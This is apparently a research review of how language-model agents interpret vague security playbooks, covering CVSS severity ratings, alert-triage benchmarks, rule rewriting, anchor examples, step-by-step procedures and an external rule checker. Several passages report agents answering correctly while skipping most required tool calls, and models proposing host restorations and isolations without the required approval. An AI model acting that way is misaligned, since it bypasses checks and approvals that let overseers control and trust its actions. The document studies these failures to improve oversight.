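- **Possible harm treated as harm the report had established.** One flaw let an attacker overwrite files. The report mentioned that the attacker could plant login keys. Every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss of confidentiality as high, although the agreed rating was "none" because the flaw disclosed no data.
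- **Serious harm treated as a change of scope.** In an example from the CVSS specification, a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all of the computer's system files. The official answer is "unchanged", because the same authority governs Word and those files. All eight models answered "changed".
- **Missing information treated as the worst case.** Models often remarked that a report was incomplete and then chose a higher rating.

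Four reports are enough to show that these confusions occur, but too few to estimate how many of the errors they cause. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, answered the Word question correctly, possibly because the specification was in its training data.

In another case, the same model still based its rating on an attack it had inferred. A report pointed out that a website let users change an account's email address without entering a password. Given the raw report, Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned that an attacker could change the address, request a new password and take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed. It rated the effects on confidentiality and integrity as high, for a score of 6.1. The researchers then had another model rearrange the report into fields that separated the reporter's claims from the effect the test had shown. On this version, Claude Opus 5.5 rated both effects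 as low, for a score of 4.2.

The CVSS formula shows how much of the drop came from those two ratings. When the scope is unchanged, version 3.1 adds two parts and rounds the sum up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − *C*) × (1 − *I*) × (1 − *A*))

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 for a high effect, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none. If the flaw has no effect on availability, the two readings give:

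| Reading of the report | Impact | Score | Exploitability that the score requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a story: *C* and *I* high | 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.18 | 6.1 | between 0.82 and 0.92 |
| Claims kept separate: *C* and *I* low | 6.42 × (1 − 0.78 × 0.78) = 2.51 | 4.2 | between 1.59 and 1.69 |

The impact falls by 2.66 points but the score by only 1.9. If the model had changed nothing else, the second score would have been 3.4 or 3.5, so it must also have changed at least one other metric in a way that raised the score. If scope and availability stayed the same, it rated the attack as easier to carry out the second time. For example, the second score would fit a complex attack across a network that needs an ordinary account and no help from a victim. Its exploitability would be 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.62, and adding the impact of 2.51 gives 4.13, which rounds up to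 4.2. Keeping the claims separate therefore reduced the rated harm by more than the final scores suggest.

Both scores are "medium", so a playbook that acts on levels would have called for the same response to either reading. A smaller change in wording did lower the level to "low". An earlier rearrangement of the report included a sentence stating that the reporter had not claimed a takeover, and with that sentence the score fell to 2.4.

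Separating the claims can also make a model too literal. In the report about overwriting files, the test had only created a harmless file. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model working without tools, rated the flaw 4.0 based on that file, although the severity depends on what an attacker could write there. Feng and colleagues conclude that the rating should depend on what an attacker can do after exploiting the flaw, and that CVSS doesn't define exactly how far to follow the consequences.

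Alerts and tickets also contain hypothetical scenarios. For example, a detection tool may describe the billing copy as something that "could expose 40,000 customers to fraud". An agent that rated severity on that possibility would usually be wrong under CVSS, as the researchers interpret it, but right under a playbook that calls for the worst plausible outcome.

### Close the alert or escalate it

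When models triage alerts, their more damaging error is closing alerts about real attacks. Three studies from 2026 measured this kind of triage, and they set the boundary differently.

| Study | What the model decides | What settles the decision | What the reference label records |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIABench | True or false positive | Whether the captured evidence shows an attack | Whether the alert was a false alarm |
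| ALERT-BENCH | Escalate or dismiss | In five common agent designs, the agent's own view of when it has seen enough | Whether the alert belongs to a staged attack |
| Canale's simulation | A verdict with a stated confidence | "Benign" at 0.7 or above closes the alert | Whether the simulator had planted an attack |

None of the labels records severity. A real attack can be too minor to need an urgent response, and an authorised administrator can cause serious data loss by mistake.

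*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIABench, a benchmark of 135 alerts and 25 longer investigations with 229 questions. It measures models against what a junior analyst should be able to do. Newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, did significantly better than earlier ones. The researchers took the investigations from training websites, where many questions gave away part of the answer. For example, "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" implies that somebody scanned the ports. With help from an experienced analyst, the researchers rewrote it to ask first whether there is evidence of scanning and only then for the address. The severity step in the billing playbook also lacks this kind of first question.

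Agents get less help in ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a staged attack. Each agent received one alert at a time and had to decide what to search for, when to stop and whether to dismiss or escalate the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 belonged to the attack. Five agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The simplest design, which makes a few searches and then answers, missed the fewest.

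The search records suggest one reason. One design, which chooses each search based on the last result, dismissed 30.3% of the attack alerts when at least one search had found something, but 98.6% when every search had come back empty. An empty result doesn't rule out an attack, because the agent may have searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. None of the five designs checked whether the agent had searched widely enough before it closed an alert, and four retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one.

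Asking the agent to check its own work made it less accurate. One design, which reviewed and revised its decisions, corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones, mostly by escalating harmless alerts. Another, which wrote questions to verify its answer, corrected 25 mistakes but introduced 132, mostly by dismissing alerts about the attack.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that may dismiss an alert only if it finds positive evidence of harmless activity or has investigated thoroughly enough. A separate agent challenges each proposed decision. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the total, so the system raised few false alarms.

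The sample makes this success hard to generalise. Two detection rules about failed requests to a web server produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that escalated only alerts from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, outperforming every agent in the study. Nobody could have known this beforehand, and on another network a broken link might trigger the same rules. But the researchers also designed their system after studying failures on these same alerts, so it needs testing on different ones.

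The agent's threshold for what counts as serious may also explain some of the missed attacks. Nearly all of the attack alerts came from the early stage, when the attacker was searching a website for hidden directories and weak plug-ins. Public websites receive such scans constantly, and some security teams ignore those that find nothing. An agent that dismisses one may have overlooked the evidence, or it may have recognised a scan and decided that it did not deserve an analyst's time. Under the label, both count as missed attacks. The strong effect of empty searches suggests that many of the misses were failures of investigation, but an experiment could separate the two explanations by also asking the agent how serious the activity was.

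A confidence threshold makes explicit part of the boundary between alerts to close and alerts to keep. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated the computer systems of a large cloud company, with 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembled them. For each alert, a language model received up to 25 of the underlying events and some background on the people and machines involved. In the basic version, the alert was closed if the model labeled it "benign" with a stated confidence of 0.7 or more. The model removed 90% of the false positives it received, but it also removed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks, so analysts would not have been alerted to them.

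By the rule used for isolating the billing host, closing an alert exactly at the 0.7 threshold is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs less than 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, times as much as a needless review. At a threshold of 0.9, the limit is 9 times. If a review costs 50 dollars and a missed attack costs 40,000, the ratio is 800 and the threshold should be about 0.999. This assumes that alerts with a stated confidence of 0.7 are harmless seven times out of ten. A model's stated confidence may not be that accurate.

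Canale tested a stricter policy, under which the model could close an alert only at a confidence of 0.9 and only if other software had not already rated the risk as very high. This recovered a third of the lost attacks. The version he recommends sends alerts with a very high risk score straight to analysts, and 80% of the detected attacks reached them this way. The model lost none of the 25 attacks left for it to decide over three simulated runs, but it lost four in three further runs. Zero out of 25 is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 11%. The simulation also had unusually complete logs. The result improved mainly because the model decided fewer cases, not because it understood "benign" better.

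These studies vary the model, the agent's design, the evidence and the threshold for closing an alert. None of them changes only the wording of the instruction, for example from "assess the severity" to "rate the worst plausible harm", and no published experiment appears to have done so with an agent's playbook. How much of an agent's error on real incidents comes from the phrase "assess the severity" is therefore unmeasured. The best available evidence is indirect and comes from the laboratory tasks with vague words and the CVSS results, in which clear definitions helped but were not enough.

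### What a reference label can prove

Each accuracy figure so far compares a model's output with a label, so the labels should be checked as carefully as the models. Feng and colleagues tried out their separated format on four reports, each of which also had a rating in the US National Vulnerability Database.

| Report | Rating agreed on Huntr | Rating in the national database |
|---|---|---|
| Running system commands | 9.3 (critical) | 8.8 (high) |
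| Running injected code | 9.4 (critical) | 9.8 (critical) |
| Changing an email address | 8.1 (high) | 3.5 (low) |

The two ratings of the fourth report, on overwriting files, are the same. Those of the email report are two levels apart because only the Huntr rating counts the account takeover. Claude Opus 5.5 did better on the raw email report (6.1) than on the version that separated the claims (4.2) when judged by the Huntr rating, but much better on the separated version when judged by the national database's rating. Anyone who knew only one of the ratings would have drawn a confident conclusion about which format works, and that conclusion would have depended on which rating they knew.

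How people produce a label can also bias it. On Huntr, one of the two parties who agree on a rating may earn more if it is higher. That would tend to raise the reference ratings and hide some of the models' exaggeration. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, participants complained that the national database did not strictly follow the official CVSS guidance.

Disagreement between raters limits how accurate even a perfect model can be. Suppose 60% of competent people answer "unchanged" for a vulnerability's scope and 40% answer "changed", as in the survey. Two of them picked at random will agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always gives the majority answer will match a random rater 60% of the time, and no model can do better without knowing who the rater is. GPT-5 matched the published scope ratings for 77% of vulnerabilities. This probably doesn't mean it understands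 scope better than the professionals do, because the survey used cases that were known to cause disputes, and a few organisations write many of the published ratings, so a model can learn their settled habits.

All six models disagreed with the availability label for 28.7% of vulnerabilities, and it is hard to tell why. The description may have lacked a fact, the models may share a misconception, or the label may be wrong. Independent ratings from several experts, each with reasons, would help distinguish these explanations. Feng and colleagues propose collecting such ratings and accepting any that an expert can defend.

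Some labels have firmer support than others. When the CVSS documents give an answer for a case, any other answer is an error under CVSS, however many people choose it. When researchers stage an attack, they know it took place, though alerts may still match attacks imperfectly. In ALERT-BENCH, three attack alerts came from log lines that also appeared in harmless activity, identical except for the time and process number. Whether the billing copy is "high" or "medium" depends on which harms the company chooses to count and how it weights them, so no comparable fact determines the rating.

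A company can still test an agent on its own past incidents if it keeps the raters' answers separate instead of averaging them. Suppose five analysts independently rate the billing copy from the information available at 02:10, and three choose "high" and two "medium". An agent that answers "medium" agrees with two analysts, while one that answers "low" agrees with none. A test that stores only the majority label counts both answers as equally wrong. The company should also ask the analysts what they would have done. If all five would have called leadership, their disagreement about the level matters for isolating the host but not for the call.

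## Experiments with explicit criteria and examples

If an agent and the analysts rate past incidents differently in a test, the easiest thing to change is the wording of the severity step. The playbook's author could add criteria, which are conditions the agent can check against evidence to decide whether "significant" applies. She could also add anchor examples, which are descriptions of cases with their correct ratings that show where the boundary between ratings lies. Researchers have tried both methods on business procedures, rules of conduct for chatbots and guides for marking essays, but apparently not yet on an incident playbook.

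### Rewriting whole procedures

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, rewrote the procedures in *SOP-Bench* and measured how often an agent then reached the right answer. The procedures cover work such as registering patients, classifying dangerous goods and vetting business customers. An older Claude model wrote them under human supervision, along with the tools and data for each task. The benchmark's developers then made some of the initially clear procedures harder to follow by adding background detail, outdated alternatives and incomplete instructions.

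Schabert and Peters compared three wordings in 12 domains, using an agent running on DeepSeek V3.2, a large model that anyone can download. The last column of the table excludes correct answers that the agent gave after calling fewer than half of the expected tools.

| Wording | Correct answers | Correct answers, shortcuts excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Plain procedure | 60.8% | 60.6% |
| Plain procedure with tool information appended | 61.5% | 61.2% |
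| Rewritten procedure | 82.6% | 78.4% |

The rewritten procedures use keywords from RFC 2119, a 1997 document that defines requirement terms for internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that the reader may depart from for a good reason, and MAY marks an option. For example, "Calculate the safety data sheet score" became an instruction that the agent MUST call a particular tool.

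Schabert and Peters report that adding only the keywords made almost no difference in early trials, but they give no figures. One might expect this result. In the severity step, for example, "If the incident is significant, the agent MUST isolate the host" makes isolation mandatory for significant incidents, but the agent still has to decide what is significant.

The version that worked also contained the exact tool and inputs for each step, decision thresholds, and instructions for edge cases. These additions were tested together, so the thresholds' share of the 21.8-point gain is unknown. Appending information about the tools (the middle row of the table) added only 0.7 points, so the agent's main problem was probably not a lack of information about which tools existed, though it may still have needed instructions on which tool to use at each step. Testing a version that added only the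 thresholds would isolate their effect.

Some evidence suggests that thresholds matter. Schabert and Peters cite AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark in which a substantial share of the failures on conditional instructions came from checking the condition incorrectly, not from carrying out the action. "If significant" is also a condition that an agent has to check before acting.

The rewritten procedures may also have had an unfair advantage. Schabert and Peters corrected wrong tool names and faulty branches in four domains after pilot runs on the same tasks they used in the final test, so the new text may fit those tasks better than others.

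About 4 points of the gain came from correct answers for which the agent skipped much of the procedure. Such answers made up 0.3% of correct answers with the plain wording and 5.1% with the rewritten wording, apparently because the clearer text let the model infer the result without looking anything up. The problem was much worse in some domains. In the main experiment, the same model vetted 73 of 90 business customers correctly with a rewritten procedure, but in 36 of those 73 cases it called fewer than half of the expected tools. The measure covers only which tools the agent called, not whether it used the results, so even the figures in the last column may be too high.

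An explicit severity step could encourage the same shortcut. Suppose a copy is significant under the billing playbook if it involves more than 10,000 customer records and no scheduled transfer explains it. An agent that sees "40,000 records" in the alert may write "significant" without checking the ticketing system for a scheduled transfer. If most large copies are unscheduled, that rating will usually be right, and a test of the ratings alone won't reveal that the agent skipped the check.

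*SOP-Bench* also favours rewriting more than the billing case does, because each of its tasks has a correct answer and human reviewers checked that the logic behind the answer was unambiguous. Someone rewriting one of these procedures can therefore work out the intended standard and write it down. That isn't possible for the billing playbook if nobody has ever chosen a threshold.

### Measuring disagreement over a rule

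When there is no correct answer, researchers can still measure whether different readers apply a rule the same way. A study by He and colleagues did this with 56 rules adapted from principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models. Five openly available models judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

The measure of disagreement is entropy. If *P*(*y*) is the share of interpreters who give the verdict *y*, then

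*D* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log *P*(*y*)

where the sum runs over all possible verdicts. With two verdicts and logarithms to base 2, *D* is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the interpreters split evenly. Among five models, one dissenter gives a *D* of 0.72 and two give 0.97. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

He and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they left the rule unchanged and told every model how to interpret it. They wrote twelve such instructions, modelled on principles that American judges use. One was to keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, and another was to ask what the rule's designer would have wanted to achieve. On the five rules that divided the models most, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models had no such instruction. The benefit depended on the rule. Many of the instructions helped with a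 rule about minimising assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with one about desiring solely humanity's benefit.

A playbook could include a similar sentence, such as "read these criteria in light of their purpose, which is to protect customers' data". This would be easy to add, but it wouldn't set a threshold for the agent.

The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. One model acted as twelve interpreters by following each of the twelve instructions in turn, while a second model proposed new wordings. In one variant, the researchers kept the wording that caused the least disagreement and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. In another, they trained the second model with a reward for agreement and a penalty for moving far from the original text. They tested the results on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

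| Original rule (abridged) | Revised rule (abridged) | *D* before | *D* after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
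| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

### Agreement without fidelity

These reductions are large, but they don't show that the models now apply each rule as its author meant it. For example, a reply containing a soup recipe clearly complies with the revised rule about torture, because it doesn't promote or condone torture. Whether it "discourages and opposes" torture is debatable, and cases like this probably caused much of the original disagreement. The revision resolved them by dropping the duty to oppose torture. If that duty was the point of the rule, the models now agree on a rule that leaves out its main purpose.

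Other revisions in the same study resolved the doubt the other way, requiring replies to condemn torture explicitly. Agreement among interpreters is no evidence of which one the author wanted. Most of the seven people who compared the selected revisions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent.

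It is easy to write an instruction that produces perfect agreement but leads to bad decisions. "Treat every incident as significant" leaves nothing to disagree about, but an agent following it isolates the billing host in the middle of a planned migration. "Treat an incident as significant only if a service has stopped" leaves very little to disagree about, but it lets a thief finish copying data as long as every service keeps running.

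In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) could test fidelity directly because people had already rated their material. Five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, used written scoring guides to score news summaries, medical conversations and chat dialogues. An editing model then rewrote the clauses in the guides that the five models disagreed on most. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way. The human ratings did not influence the rewriting.

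For the summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised the models' agreement with one another from 0.577 to 0.646, where 1 is perfect agreement. Rewriting the other clauses left it almost unchanged at 0.572, so disagreement was a useful guide to unclear wording. But the models' agreement with the experts didn't improve. It was 0.501 before the rewriting and 0.494 after, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two raters put every pair of items in the same order and −1 if they always choose opposite orders. For the other two kinds of material, neither type of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance.

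On all three datasets, the models agreed slightly less with people after the editor rewrote the disputed clauses than after it rewrote the others, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Han and Kim suggest that an editor without human ratings can't know which reading of a clause the human raters had in mind, and so may commit all the models to a different one. Their experiment is limited because the editor and three of the five models come from Anthropic, and failing to detect an improvement doesn't prove that there was none.

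They recommend using disagreement between models to find unclear clauses, and using a small set of human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

### Adding examples

Anchor examples can supply some of this missing information, because each contains a person's judgement. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested anchor examples with two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The models marked school essays and judged whether chatbot replies had followed instructions, and the researchers compared the models' scores with existing human scores.

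The models received the criteria in one of three ways: all in one request, each in a separate request, or each in a separate request with three scored examples and, where available, extra context. The table shows the models' agreement with people, again as Kendall's τ.

| Task | Model | One request | Separate requests | Separate requests, context and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice in essays on one topic | GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
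| Word choice in essays on one topic | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Following instructions | GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Following instructions | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

In the essay task, examples and context raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on every criterion, significantly in most cases, but sometimes lowered Llama's. On the second task, nearly all of the gain came from asking about each criterion separately. When all the questions were in one request, the models answered "yes" too often, possibly because their first judgement influenced the rest.

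The essay examples may have helped more because they answered the same assignment as the essay being assessed. On the second task, the examples involved different instructions and criteria. By the same logic, an earlier leak of billing data might help an agent rate the billing copy, while a ransomware case might not.

Examples may also need explanations. The original essay guides included 10 to 18 examples. When the researchers cut these to three, GPT-4o's agreement with people fell for the two topics whose examples came with explanations (from 0.437 to 0.387 and from 0.695 to 0.687). It rose for the third topic, whose examples had only scores (from 0.629 to 0.644). Huynh and colleagues suggest that the explanations could matter more than the scores, although the third guide was also more specific to its topic.

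If an example's rating comes without an explanation, an agent may copy the wrong feature. Suppose the leak in an anchor example rated severe involved 60,000 payment records and an address abroad, and happened on a weekend. The agent can't tell from the rating alone which of these made the leak severe, so it might underrate a worse leak that happens on a Tuesday. Direct measurements of such copying are hard to find, but an experiment with physics essays comes close to one.

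In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models mark 55 scripts of five essays each. Without examples, the models marked more harshly than people, and their marks varied more. With marked examples, their average was close to the human average, and their marks varied less than human marks. But the models' ranking of the scripts remained almost unrelated to the human ranking. The examples seem to have taught the models which marks to expect, but not how to recognise a better essay. Human markers also disagreed about these essays, so there may not have been a stable ranking to learn. Model and human rankings were much more similar on exam questions with more definite answers.

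A company will notice this failure only if it compares the agent's ratings with its analysts' ratings incident by incident. Suppose the analysts rate 60% of incidents low, 30% medium and 10% high, and the agent uses the three levels in the same proportions but assigns them at random. The agent's monthly totals look right, and it agrees with the analysts on 46% of incidents (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). But on average it gives a high rating to only one in ten of the incidents that the analysts rate high.

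### Cases that the criteria do not settle

Hart's warning that lawmakers cannot foresee every case applies to severity criteria too. No published experiment appears to test severity criteria on exceptions their writers had not foreseen. But there is evidence that models follow a faulty standard when they are given one. When Yeadon and colleagues supplied false solutions to the exam questions, the models marked less accurately, although they ranked the responses about as well as before. An agent may likewise apply a badly chosen threshold without noticing the error.

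A programming error in *SOP-Bench* shows the same danger in a procedure. The error made a tool for checking barcodes on warehouse packages disagree with the correct answer in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that followed the procedure perfectly could score at most 58.7%. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 45% when software gave it the procedure one step at a time and it used the tool as instructed. It scored 57% when it had the whole procedure at once, because it ignored the tool and read the barcode information directly from the task data. Departing from the procedure produced better answers but hid the error, which Schabert and Peters discovered from the records of the runs that followed the procedure.

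Whether criteria are still worth having depends on how common exceptions are and what they cost. Schabert and Peters' figures can serve for a rough calculation, with shortcuts excluded. Suppose explicit criteria raise the share of correct decisions in ordinary cases from 60.6% to 78.4% but are always wrong in exceptional ones, while open wording is right 60.6% of the time in both. If *e* is the share of exceptions and a mistake in an exceptional case costs *k* times as much as one in an ordinary case, the criteria are better when

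(1 − *e*) × 0.178 > *e* × *k* × 0.606

If all mistakes are equally serious, the criteria are the better choice as long as exceptions make up less than about 23% of cases. If a mistake in an exceptional case is ten times as serious, the limit falls to about 3%. The percentages come from other kinds of work, so a company would need its own figures.

Models overlook a larger share of requirements when a prompt contains many, so adding a criterion for each exception isn't a complete solution. Ordinary cases also still require some judgement. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), models came closest to human raters where the description of a level referred to something visible in the text. Where its meaning seemed to depend on the raters' habits or on a comparison group, such as other essays by language learners, every language model erred in the same direction. The models may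 have read the criteria too literally, but they may also share biases from training or tend to avoid top marks. In a playbook, "more than 10,000 customer records" refers to something visible, while "unusual for this account" does so only if the agent can see what the account normally does.

Partly met criteria are another source of disagreement. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three models with expert raters on 100 samples. When the experts considered a criterion violated, the models agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but they were systematically less likely than the experts to judge a criterion met. If agents share this strictness, its effect on the billing host depends on the criterion's wording. Suppose a database engineer answers the agent's question with "that's probably ours". A strict agent would isolate the host if the playbook said "wait only if the database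 team has confirmed the transfer", but would wait if it said "isolate only if the evidence shows theft".

Negative wording can cause an error even when the agent has the facts right. Under one of the medical criteria in Han and Kim's experiment, a reply fails if it asks the user follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply had asked such questions and should fail, but then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna recorded the same wrong verdict without an explanation. This mistake is more likely with a field labelled "not authorised: true or false" than with one labelled "authorised: yes, no or unknown".

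A playbook could use the RFC 2119 keywords to allow exceptions without returning to "if significant". It could say that when the criteria hold, the agent MUST notify leadership and SHOULD isolate the host, and that it MUST record its reason if it leaves the host connected. Schabert and Peters don't report whether their models treated SHOULD differently from MUST, so a company that relies on the distinction would have to test its agent on both ordinary leaks and planned migrations, to see whether it leaves the host connected only when it has a good reason.

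## Experiments with structured procedures, outside checks and questions to people

An agent that receives even a carefully worded playbook all at once can skip a step or act without permission. Some remedies therefore have software release the steps one at a time, have a program check the agent's plan against fixed rules, or have the agent ask a person.

### One step at a time

In their main experiment, Schabert and Peters delivered the same rewritten procedures in two ways. Some agents had the whole procedure in their instructions. Others called a tool that released one step at a time, and they had to carry out each step and send back a structured record of what they had done before receiving the next, so they couldn't read ahead or change the order. Four models worked through 13 domains of *SOP-Bench*, for 15,475 trials in total. The table covers the 12 domains in which the researchers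 could measure whether an agent had followed the procedure.

| Model | Trials that followed the procedure (whole text → step by step) | Correct answers, shortcuts excluded | Change in all correct answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 |

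An agent counted as following the procedure if it called at least half of the expected tools. The share of trials in which an agent answered correctly without following the procedure fell from 2.1–4.5% to 0.2–0.3%.

Ministral, by far the smallest of the four models, gained the most because it had trouble working out its next step from a long document. Given the whole text, it used an average of 20 different tool sequences per domain. A short instruction that named one action and one tool removed that difficulty. But about two thirds of its 6.5-point gain came from questions it had already answered correctly by a shortcut and now answered by following the steps. Correct answers, however they were reached, rose by 2.3 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. The larger models could already reconstruct the procedure, so the main change for them was fewer lucky guesses.

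This trade-off is clearest in the vetting of business customers. DeepSeek V3.2 had given 73 correct answers there, 37 by following the procedure and the rest by shortcuts. Working step by step, it got only 35 of the 90 cases right, all by following the procedure. It lost the correct answers it had reached by shortcuts and did not gain more by following the procedure. A company may still prefer the step-by-step approach if it wants the agent to check for a migration every time.

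Part of the improvement is built into the method, because the tool withholds each step until the agent reports on the previous one. The measure is also lenient. Under a stricter measure that requires the agent to call every expected tool, the share counted as following the procedure falls with step-by-step delivery for GLM 5 (from 87% to 84%) and Kimi K2.5 (from 89% to 83%). The benchmark doesn't list the tools each task actually needs, so Schabert and Peters couldn't establish which measure is more accurate.

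Agents in the step-by-step condition also received extra instructions, which may have contributed to the results. One told them to treat an empty tool result as a success. That may suit the benchmark's simulated tools, but in an investigation it could lead agents to dismiss attacks after empty searches, as some ALERT-BENCH agents did.

Step-by-step delivery cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, mostly because the software sent the growing conversation to the model again at every step. DeepSeek V3.2 took 94 seconds per task instead of 33. The extra minute doesn't matter for most office work, but the billing copy would continue during that time.

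### A vague step delivered alone

Suppose the tool releases only the instruction "Assess the severity". The agent must now return a severity rating before it can reach the isolation step, but the tool checks only that it has returned one. The agent still has to decide which harm to rate and how much harm counts as "significant", and it has no more information about the company's standard than before. Schabert and Peters write that the method "repairs process errors, not judgement", and that a poorly specified procedure leads to consistent but wrong execution.

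Delivering a vague step alone can withhold useful information from the agent. When agents received one step at a time, accuracy without shortcuts, averaged over the four models, fell by 21.6 points in a video classification task and by 14.0 in a task on the abuse of referral bonuses. Both tasks use decision trees in which a later step can affect how to read an earlier one. The same could happen with the billing playbook if it mentions planned maintenance only in the notification step. An agent that receives one step at a time would rate the copy before reading that line, which might otherwise have led it to look for a migration first.

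The order of the conditions matters for a similar reason. In pilot runs on customer complaints, the agent was 14 points less accurate when it received the instructions step by step than when it received the whole text. The step records showed that this happened because the agent checked the conditions for escalating a complaint before those for treating it as resolved, and stopped at the first match. Another agent read the records and reversed the order within a minute, which reduced the gap to 4 points.

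Such records would also help a company examine severity ratings, since they include what the agent had found when it wrote "medium". With the customer complaints, however, the researchers could tell that something was wrong because they had the correct answers. If nobody has decided how severe the billing copy is, the company can use the record to see how the agent reached its rating, but not whether the rating is right.

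### A rule checker outside the model

A rule checker is an ordinary program that compares an agent's proposed actions with fixed rules before anyone carries them out. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 200 closed incidents from the security operations centre of an unnamed financial organisation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each incident and recommended actions, but could not execute them. They chose from a list of five: collect forensic evidence, isolate a host, reset administrator passwords, block an outside address and restore a host. Each model did this twice per incident, once with a few lines of policy in the prompt and once without, which produced 800 plans.

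| Rule | Violations in 800 plans |
|---|---|
| Isolate the host if its logs show a specific remote-control command | 0 |
| Collect evidence before restoring a host | 0 |
| Restore a host only with approval | 431 |
| Isolate a host only with approval | 35 |

The policy text raised the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's plans with a violation from 36% to 87%, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 54% to 47%. Nearly all of the change came from restoring hosts, which Claude proposed without approval in 65 plans when the policy text was absent and 173 when it was present. The checker removed all 466 unapproved actions.

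These results cover only the two approval rules, because none of the 200 real incidents contained the remote-control command and no model proposed restoring a host before collecting evidence. The remote-control rule leaves nothing to interpretation, since software can search the logs for two fixed strings, but it applied to none of these incidents.

Barbieri and colleagues report that the checker did not remove any action that the plans shared with the analysts' own records, but it had no opportunity to do so. The analysts' records contained no restorations, and the checker removed 35 isolations, the same number that the models had proposed but the analysts had not carried out.

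The main advantage of such a checker is that it always gives the same result for the same plan, regardless of which model wrote the plan or how the prompt was worded. The billing company could use one to enforce the rule that only a named manager may take billing offline, even if the playbook doesn't mention the rule.

A checker can't determine whether the copy is significant, and it detects a missing action only if a rule requires that action. Analysts had reset administrator passwords in 191 of the incidents, for which the models wrote 764 plans. The models left the reset out of 515 of those plans, about two thirds, without breaking a rule. In the billing case, a checker that looks only for unapproved actions would also pass a plan to do nothing on the grounds that the copy is "not significant".

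### What "requires approval" asks for

The high violation rates depend on the interpretation of an ambiguous phrase. "Restoring a host requires approval" can mean that the agent must not put the action in its plan until somebody has approved it, or that the agent may propose the action for approval. In their main analysis, Barbieri and colleagues use the stricter meaning and count any proposal to restore a host as a violation unless the incident file contains an approval.

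The prompt gave the models good reasons to choose the other meaning. It described their role as recommending actions for an analyst to review and told them they couldn't approve anything. With or without the policy lines, it marked the actions that needed approval. The answer format was a plain list of actions, so a model couldn't write "restore the host, if the manager agrees". A junior analyst with the same form might well include the restoration because her manager has to see it.

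Claude may have read the policy as a description of how to restore a host properly, with evidence first and approval before execution. The study didn't test this explanation. Each policy line also named the correction the checker would apply, which counts against the explanation because it might have suggested that unapproved actions didn't belong in the plan.

Even on the more generous reading, the policy text made Claude's plans less useful. Barbieri and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the checker sent unapproved actions to a person instead of deleting them. With the policy text, Claude's plans would have produced 182 requests for 200 incidents, compared with 73 without it. Counting those requests, 67% of the actions in its plans with the policy text matched the analysts' records, compared with 93% when the checker deleted the unapproved actions.

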